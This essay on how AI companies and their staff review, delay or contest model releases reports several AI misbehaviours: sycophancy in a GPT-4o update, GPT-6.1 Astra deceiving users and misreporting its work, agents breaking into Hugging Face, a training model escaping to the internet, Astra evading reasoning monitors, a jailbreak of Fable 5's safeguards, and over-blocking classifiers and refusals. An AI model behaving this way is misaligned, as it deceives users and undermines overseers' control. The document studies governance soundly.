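OpenAI has described one case in which it released a model despite testers' doubts. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users and encourage their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and explained what had happened in a post that May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

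According to that post, some expert testers had reported before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The automated tests looked good, and so did a trial with a small share of users. OpenAI had no test that specifically measured flattery. It chose to rely on the users' favourable response and later called this the wrong decision.

The testers had several advantages over the objectors of 1945. The company had asked for their views, the testers gave them in time, and the decision-makers evidently heard them. They lost because they had only an impression to set against the other side's numbers. The Preparedness Framework was probably little help to them, because flattery falls outside the three areas it covers and the April revision had moved persuasion into OpenAI's other policies.

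The post did not name the testers or the people who overruled them. The mistake caused OpenAI some embarrassment, and it hurriedly withdrew the release, but some users had already received bad advice. OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence was hard to measure.

### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI classed as Critical. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself.

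OpenAI published the classification on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100 percent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, staff built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led sessions, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system.

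The company released Astra on 3 September. A limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers were to follow within days, Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers initially got its most advanced cyber features, which OpenAI planned to extend to more people who defend computer systems.

OpenAI's account includes much evidence about the model but almost none about how the company decided to release it. The company wrote that "we believe" the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. It did not report what the Safety Advisory Group had recommended, which executive approved the release, or whether the board's committee had reviewed it. It also mentioned no objections, which could mean that everyone agreed or that OpenAI kept the disagreement private.

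It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its own rule about halting development. The company never stopped all work on Astra, although it had not updated the framework as it had expected to. On 28 August, four days before announcing that Astra was Critical, it restarted a large training run for future versions of the model. OpenAI's defenders can reasonably argue that the framework requires a halt only until the company has specified suitable safeguards, and that OpenAI had set stricter requirements by then. But this means the company wrote the standard while preparing the model that had to meet it, so the same people could judge what was safe enough and how long they were willing to wait.

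OpenAI had some evidence that the safeguards worked. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59 percent for Sol. OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack the surrounding security systems when given very hard tasks. Sol tried to in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none.

However, OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI's monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and Astra was less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI said that these results came mainly from tests in which people had told the model to hide, and that Astra broke security rules less often overall. The company released the model knowing of this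 weakness, which is the kind of remaining risk that the framework lets executives accept.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, later found that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks through a target's software suppliers in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's description of Astra as its best-behaved model so far, but the institute and OpenAI used different tests, so both results may be correct. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical safety report published with the release, has a section on the institute's alignment tests, so OpenAI had at least some of the institute's results by then.

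OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that holding Astra back came with "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company estimated that monitoring a model added about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run it. Axios noted in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that the limits would also prevent some agencies and businesses from using the model to find and fix their own weaknesses.

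### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI announced that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October as planned. In internal tests, the model had deceived users more often than its predecessor, sometimes misreporting what it had and hadn't done. It had also continued with tasks without asking permission and had tried to use outside tools when that might be unsafe.

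Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on reporting its work to users. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment. According to Mint's report, the trade-off in this case was that OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but a more persistent model was also more likely to do things nobody had authorised.

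Jain's unit ran or oversaw safety work and Jain explained the result in public, so the safety staff clearly mattered. But the published accounts don't show whether Jain made the decision, advised the chief executive, or announced one that several people had agreed on. They also don't mention the Safety Advisory Group, which may well have been involved, because the framework requires protection against misbehaviour in models with High or Critical cyber capability, and OpenAI gives lying to users as an example of evidence that a model is misaligned.

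The cancellation resembles the GPT-4o case, except that OpenAI released the GPT-4o update. In both, the problem was the model's behaviour towards users rather than any new ability to cause mass harm. OpenAI had to weigh testers' impressions against good scores in 2025, but in 2026 the tests themselves showed the problem. It had tests for deception by September 2026, whereas it had none for flattery at the time of the GPT-4o update. OpenAI's promise after GPT-4o may have helped, but the later case does not fully test it, because nobody is known to have asked OpenAI to cancel a release on impressions alone.

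OpenAI lost an important product launch but kept most of its investment. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), a Russian-language summary of the Journal's report, the company expected to use GPT-6.1 Astra as a base for further training and new models in the GPT-6 series. It published a safety report on GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. On 17 November, about seven weeks after the cancellation, it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers a successor to the cancelled Astra and a new Sol.

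### Training and internal use

A review before release cannot prevent harm that a model causes earlier. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model responsible was unreleased and was not Astra. OpenAI had run the test without the safeguards it used on public products at the time. After further tests, OpenAI concluded that those safeguards would have prevented the attack.

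The framework covered some agents that only employees could use, and it allowed for tests during development if staff expected a severe risk. But OpenAI's monitoring concentrated on internal use of its leading models and on its largest training runs, and left out some other runs in which models could use tools. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation that the company had underestimated what the model could do. The provision for tests during development fails when staff underestimate the danger, because it depends on them expecting a severe risk.

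OpenAI then paused several kinds of work, including work involving reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

| Work that OpenAI stopped | Reason | How the pause ended |
|---|---|---|
| Research use of leading models that could run code or reach the internet | Hugging Face incident | Staff cleared each type of work separately |
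| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra | Resumed after two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Need for better safeguards and more evidence of good behaviour | Restarted on 28 August |
| Internal Astra work below the new security standard | Possible Critical cyber capability, announced on 7 August | Work could resume once it met the standard |
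| Training, testing and tool use with the most capable models | A model in training reached the internet on 20 September | Ended after 11 days |

These pauses delayed Astra, but none was a decision to cancel a release. The September pause and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI announced the same month, had separate causes. The model that reached the internet was a research model that was supposed to work offline. It exploited a weakness in the system that looks up internet addresses and contacted a public chatbot.

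OpenAI's accounts don't identify who ordered the pauses. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying that researchers' work would remain stopped for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements. Researchers who wanted to continue had to meet those requirements first, so a safety reviewer did not have to win an argument over each project.

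The August rules also gave technical staff a power over training that the Safety Advisory Group lacks over releases. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is close to a veto, at least for a few hours, because the staff can act without first persuading an executive, though executives can presumably restart the work later.

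The September incident was an early test of these rules, with mixed results. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but staff took about another two and a half hours to stop the training run. That was much longer than the rules allowed if the alert was of the most serious kind, as an escape to the internet probably should have been. OpenAI has since built a central control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, but the control helps only if someone gives the order promptly.

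For Astra, OpenAI also introduced an alignment test that a model had to pass before employees could use it. Jain still distinguished internal use from release, saying in Axadle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* that the company wanted development to be safe everywhere but had "an extremely high bar" for models it shipped to users. Employees could therefore work with a model that OpenAI considered unfit for customers.

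### Whether the reviewers changed the outcome

Supporters of the process can point to decisions that went against OpenAI's commercial interests. The company delayed its most capable model, restricted the features that made it unusual, and cancelled the next version just before a conference where it might have shown that version. The framework had defined the Critical threshold more than a year before Astra existed, so nobody could have set it to suit that model. Once staff had evidence that Astra might have reached the threshold, executives could not have carried on as before without ignoring a published commitment. OpenAI made that even harder by publishing the finding on 7 August, within a day of reaching it.

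The same events also fit a simpler explanation, that executives agreed with the reviewers and would have acted without them. OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company, and similar incidents at government websites followed. Another incident involving a released model could have harmed the company far more than a few weeks' delay. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had joined calls for slower development earlier in September. Customers are also unlikely to trust an agent that misreports its own work, as GPT-6.1 Astra did, so even a company with no interest in catastrophic risk might have held the model back.

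This explanation is hard to rule out because OpenAI does not routinely publish the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. OpenAI promises in the framework to explain its reasoning for major releases to the public, but only employees can ask what the group advised. Outsiders therefore cannot count how often executives rejected the group's advice, or how often the group softened a recommendation because it expected a rejection. Of the three cases, only the GPT-4o update is known to have involved a disagreement, and the decision-makers overruled the testers.

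But if the executives agreed with the reviewers, the process may be part of the reason. They learned of Astra's abilities from tests that the framework required, and the framework attached consequences to the label "Critical". In 1945 Stimson could say that he had reached his conclusions independently of his scientific advisers. An OpenAI executive could hardly say the same about whether a model can break out of a browser. The reviewers probably had considerable influence over the executives' beliefs about the model, even if they had no influence over their goals.

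That influence depends on OpenAI keeping people to do the tests, and outsiders have disputed whether it has. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. According to an update in Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI denied this and said the team remained. Even if the report was wrong, the executives who receive the group's advice control the money and staff behind it.

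### Changes since the summer of 2026

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release, but no new version seems to have appeared by the end of November. The Safety Advisory Group therefore presumably has the same formal powers as in April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI had published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* on how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. That document leaves the Preparedness Framework in place for practices that go beyond the law's requirements. OpenAI could probably weaken those practices more easily than the ones the law requires.

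OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes a different way of controlling training, in which developers would have to document the safety of any advanced reinforcement learning run before continuing it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough, and the nuclear and aviation industries already use them. OpenAI described its version as something to aim for and was still writing the rules. If OpenAI makes the rules binding, people who want to continue a training run will have to show that it is safe, and an objector will only need to find a gap in their argument.

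On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI has let four outside organisations place assessors inside the company, starting with a pilot it described that month.

At the end of November OpenAI proposed that all leading developers be required to prove they had adequate safeguards before moving to a higher level of capability, so that cautious companies would not suffer commercially. According to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (РБК-Україна), OpenAI cited its own September pause as a step it had taken despite losing ground to competitors. The company had an obvious interest in asking its competitors to accept the same delays. But if it is right that pausing loses ground to competitors, its reviewers will find it harder to get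 the next pause unless other companies stop too.

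## Release policy and military limits at Anthropic

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rewrote its release policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), partly because it feared that a developer that paused alone would fall behind less careful rivals. The policy is voluntary, like OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic issued five versions of it between February and July. In the same year the US government barred Claude from military contracts and, separately, issued an order that took Anthropic's newest models off the market for more than two weeks. Anthropic was therefore the decision-maker in some disputes and the objector in others.

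### Who approves a release

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, contains four capability thresholds. They cover help with making known chemical or biological weapons, help with designing new ones, sabotage by models that people rely on heavily, and the automation of research, especially AI research. None covers cyberattacks, the main worry in the company's most closely watched releases of 2026.

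Specialists at Anthropic assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. Colleagues then look for gaps and weak methods in the draft. The report and their criticism go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. Those two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or release. They share their decision, the report and the criticism with the board of directors. The people in charge are therefore more likely than Stimson was to see what a critic wrote.

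The Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to develop or release models, reviews major contracts, and decides how to interpret the policy. On paper, these decisions require the officer's consent, a power that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group lacks. But Anthropic does not explain in the policy what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree, and the officer is a company employee, so it is hard to know how much this power would matter in a serious dispute.

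Anthropic also created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company, and gave it the power to elect a majority of the board over time. The board and the Trust normally learn of a decision after the two executives have made it. The executives need their approval of the Risk Report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already make much of the danger unavoidable. In that case, the board and the Trust have a real right of consent, which OpenAI's board lacks. But the executives make the case for going ahead, so they have some control over whether it relies on that argument.

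Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. Outside review is required only when a report covers a model past the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The executives have usually approved the report by then. Anthropic can release models between Risk Reports, but it must publish a separate analysis of any model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

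Ordinary staff can also see most of the evidence. At least 200 employees receive the full Risk Report, and everyone with regular clearance gets a version with few deletions. Until July, everyone with regular clearance was supposed to get the full version. Anthropic said it made the change because it had grown and needed "greater internal compartmentalization" of its most sensitive information, a milder version of Groves's wartime policy.

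Employees can report a suspected breach of the policy, anonymously if they wish, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not answer to that officer. If the report concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company promises to investigate, protect the person from retaliation, and promptly tell the board about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. A change Anthropic (2026) announced in March also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. These channels are for breaches of the policy, so an employee who thinks a permitted release is unwise has to argue against it during the internal review.

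### The pledge to pause

In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it replaced in February, Anthropic promised not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards. The policy grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels. If a model needed the stricter level, ASL-3, and Anthropic could not provide it immediately, the company would quickly reduce the risk to an acceptable level through temporary measures. The pledge depended on how dangerous Anthropic's own models were, regardless of what its competitors did.

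The current policy commits Anthropic to delay in only two situations, both involving a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic clearly has such a model before anyone else, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but could not automate research, would trigger neither commitment. Anthropic added in April that it remains free to pause in other circumstances.

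When it announced the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said the thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models appeared before such studies could finish. The company had adopted the stricter safeguards anyway in May 2025, but found that its uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act.

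Anthropic also thought that it could not meet some of the later requirements alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND described the highest standard for protecting a model from theft as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose. In the policy, the company argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, though it concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

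Critics think the company gave up the most important part of the policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an exchange in which Nathan Calvin complained that the new version "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when Anthropic cannot give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei answered with a list of decisions that had hurt the company, including the delay of its Mythos model and its clash with the Defense Department. The blogger accepts that these decisions hurt Anthropic but thinks other considerations forced it to make several of them.

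Amodei's examples show that Anthropic sometimes accepts a loss for safety, but they do not address Calvin's point about commitments. A promise helps a reviewer because executives have already agreed how to respond to a finding. Under the new policy, a reviewer who shows that the safeguards are too weak must usually also persuade executives that the weakness justifies a delay. The older promise had its own weakness, since the company could and did rewrite it before it became hard to keep.

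Anthropic has since voluntarily delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve its safeguards. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he said that no incident had prompted it and that staff had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. He also introduced a 14-day wait before the company uses a new leading model to improve later ones, although he recommended waits of 60 to 90 days.

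### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyber capabilities, to selected organisations. The company changed who could use the model and when, but did not rule out its use. The model's cyber capabilities did not cross any threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, because none of the thresholds covers cyberattacks. The restriction is therefore better evidence that executives were willing to hold back a model than that the policy could make them do so.

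Anthropic used a similar arrangement for the next generation. On 9 June it released one model in two forms (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards. It set the classifiers to block many harmless requests so that a minor failure would not expose the most dangerous abilities.

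Three days later, on 12 June, the government imposed export controls on both models. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, the directive came from the Department of Commerce and barred access by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States. It applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, TechRadar reported in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone in order to comply.

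The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. It found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including some from other companies, could produce the same demonstration.

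Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also interfered more often with ordinary programming. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. The public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

This account comes mainly from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that its model was safe. If its test results are right, the Amazon report revealed a gap in the safeguards but little new danger, and the government overreacted. An official with only three days' experience of the model might still have preferred to stop access before investigating. Anthropic's technical response did not prevent the suspension, though it may have helped to end it.

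Anthropic's internal reviewers had approved the release of Fable 5, or at least had not stopped it, and outside researchers produced the evidence that led to its withdrawal from the market. The government had a full veto that did not require Anthropic's consent, and the veto still worked after release because Anthropic ran the model on servers it controlled.

Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that officials could test the models and their safeguards before a broad release. It also began drafting a common scale for the severity of safeguard failures with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate each failure by how much an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how hard it is to discover. If governments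 adopt the scale, the companies that drafted it will have helped shape how officials assess their models.

### The dispute with the Department of Defense

In July 2025, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department, now also called the Department of War. The two sides later failed to agree on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The department wanted access for "all lawful purposes", according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

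On 3 March 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The designation allows the department to bar a company's products from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it. Anthropic had therefore risked more than its own contract, because other firms might also have to stop using Claude in defence work.

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which reached opposite results.

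| | Federal court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law at issue | A military procurement law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Free speech | The department had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out | The department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
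| Result | Designation unlawful; permanent injunction | Designation lawful, by 2–1 |

The difference in wording mattered because the appeals court held that the supply-chain act was broader than the procurement law and did not require a hostile motive, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The court did not reject the San Francisco court's reading of the procurement law.

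The department argued that soldiers could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary of the ruling, reports two pieces of evidence that the court accepted. Claude had refused some questions from researchers at one agency, and the company had described a possible military operation as a breach of its terms of use.

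The evidence had weaknesses. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude once it was in use. The court thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The department also failed to follow procedures the law required before an exclusion, but the majority treated this as a harmless error. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the act required malicious intent, which would have made the designation unlawful.

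By the middle of November, Anthropic had challenged the appeals court's decision, but the designation under the supply-chain act remained in force. The California injunction still blocks the other designation. The department can direct contractors to remove Anthropic's products from department contracts, and it had set a deadline of 30 September to end all its own dealings with the company.

### What a supplier can refuse

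Anthropic could refuse the contract terms the department wanted for using Claude, a right no scientist at Los Alamos or Chicago had. It could also publish its objection and sue the government, and it won one of its two cases.

A supplier can also influence how a product is used through its design. The appeals court reasoned that Claude's training might limit military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model afterwards. Parsons had a similar influence through the bomb's design, but nobody in Washington reviewed his choices. In Anthropic's case, the Defense Department noticed what Claude's training might prevent and used it as a reason to exclude the company.

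Anthropic's refusal applied only to its own models. The department could buy from other suppliers, including Google, and could still develop autonomous weapons or surveillance systems without Claude. Britain's right of consent under the Quebec Agreement, by contrast, covered the use of the bomb itself.

Accountability was a reason not to give scientists a veto in 1945, and it applies to companies too, so the department had good reason to reject a supplier that wanted to limit lawful operations. But declining to sell something for a particular purpose is different from deciding how the military may fight, and a written limit that officers know about in advance is less dangerous than an unexpected refusal mid-operation. The department's concern is therefore a better reason for not relying on Claude itself than for also excluding Claude from contractors' work, although the appeals court accepted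 that no less restrictive measure was reasonably available.

The ruling could make other suppliers more cautious. In National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, lawyers warn that the government might now use the act against American companies whose restrictions conflict with what it wants to do. A company with large defence customers would have to consider losing all of them before insisting on a limit. Anthropic has not visibly given up, and in October it announced a new usage policy that, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?*, seems to clarify its position on weapons and surveillance.

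### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them with access similar to an employee's, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. Later that month Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and pledged in it to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so the government cannot use it to force a company to admit an auditor or follow the auditor's advice.

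Anthropic reported on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-level access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

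METR's strongest power is over publication. Anthropic cannot veto its findings and can demand only narrowly defined deletions, which METR may criticise publicly without revealing the deleted material. Franck's group had no such protection from the Army's censors. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they worried about trade secrets.

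Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report and needs the company's permission to publish. Anthropic is also working with an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face in October. Anthropic plans a middle level of access at which evaluators would see more and could publish without approval.

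In November METR reported under this arrangement that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI as they would have without it. A model can cross the RSP's threshold for automating AI research if progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. But Anthropic compares the current pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much. It clarified in July that a steady overall pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. METR's figure alone therefore does not show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic still decides which measure of speed counts toward the threshold, even when an evaluator measures progress independently.

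Anthropic had activated part of the RSP by 19 November, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report. If that part concerns the research threshold, the rules on compulsory outside review and delay could start to take practical effect.

Evaluators still depend on the company's cooperation. Anthropic chooses whom to admit, though the Trust must approve those who formally review a Risk Report, and the published terms give METR no power to stop a release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed making embedded evaluators part of federal law, along with compulsory risk assessments, testing and limits on the speed of development. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi, the blogger who had reported Amodei's exchange with Calvin,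 argues that even the best of Anthropic's current practices are "still woefully inadequate", so persuading other companies to copy them would not make the race safe.

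## Staff protest at AI companies

Most employees of an AI company have no part in its release reviews. If they object to a decision, they can write to management, sign an open letter, speak to the press or resign. The Szilard petition of 1945 stayed secret for thirteen years, whereas a protest at an AI company can be in the news the same day. Employees have publicly challenged particular contracts and, more recently, asked for limits on the whole industry.

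### Project Maven, 2018

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage to help select targets, and Google was one of its contractors. By early April 2018, more than 3,100 Google employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to withdraw from the project, according to eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018). "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war," they wrote in the letter, which is reproduced in Software Ethics Casebook's *April 2018 Open Letter*. They also wanted Google to enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

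Google's management at first refused. By the middle of May the letter had nearly 4,000 signatures and about a dozen employees had resigned. Gizmodo (2018) called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. One employee who left had become "less and less impressed" with how the company responded to people's concerns. Some who resigned had other complaints, including Google's sponsorship of a conservative political conference. More than a thousand AI researchers signed a separate letter supporting the employees.

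Two weeks after the resignations, Google met with employees and then announced that it would not seek another Maven contract when the current one expired in 2019, according to Privacy International's *Google employees resign to protest work for US military*. It also promised ethical principles for its use of AI. Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) describes the published principles as a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

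The employees got less than they asked for, since Google let the contract run to its end and did not give up all military work. The decision also applied only to Google, so the Pentagon could find other contractors. The episode is still good evidence of influence, because management had defended the contract before abandoning it, and the people who changed its mind had no formal say.

### Military contracts since 2025

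In February 2025, less than seven years after making its pledge, Google revised its principles and removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its public website. The company had made the pledge to its staff and the public, and could withdraw it without anyone's consent.

Staff protested again in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for every lawful purpose and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen the restrictions Anthropic had kept, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies later signed contracts that permitted any lawful use.

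OpenAI's contract caused more trouble for the company's management, partly because OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's limits. Employees objected, some customers boycotted ChatGPT, and at least one senior employee resigned. The chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Staff and customers were complaining at the same time, so it is hard to say which group influenced his decision.

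Google's employees achieved less. When news of its likely deal leaked in late April, nearly 600 of them signed a protest letter, and by early May about a thousand had. Google responded in a memo to staff that it "proudly" worked with the military. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the contract. He complained that Google had affirmed it "can't veto usage".

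The contract states that Google's technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. According to Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, Google must also remove technical safeguards that block lawful government use. If he is right, Google's engineers cannot limit military use through the model's design either. Bullock thought that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee some protection against mass surveillance, but he cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of it and that other clauses might undermine the guarantee.

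Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, gave several reasons why staff now have less influence. Layoffs and cost-cutting have weakened them, she said, and technology workers had never organised well because companies used to treat them generously. She said Google also shut down its internal social network and many of its mailing lists after Maven, which made organising harder. An anonymous DeepMind researcher said some colleagues did not know about the 2026 letter because Google had never clearly told them about the contract.

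Refusing had also become riskier. Google dropped Maven in 2018 without any known penalty from the government. By 2026, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing, and OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted similar terms. Staff with as much power as in 2018 might still have lost under those conditions, so the two Google protests are weak evidence about the effect of staff power alone.

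### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They added that society might need "the option to buy time", but that competition pressured each company and country not to slow down alone.

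The signers asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said that "they don't want a pause" but were worried about how the technology was advancing (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

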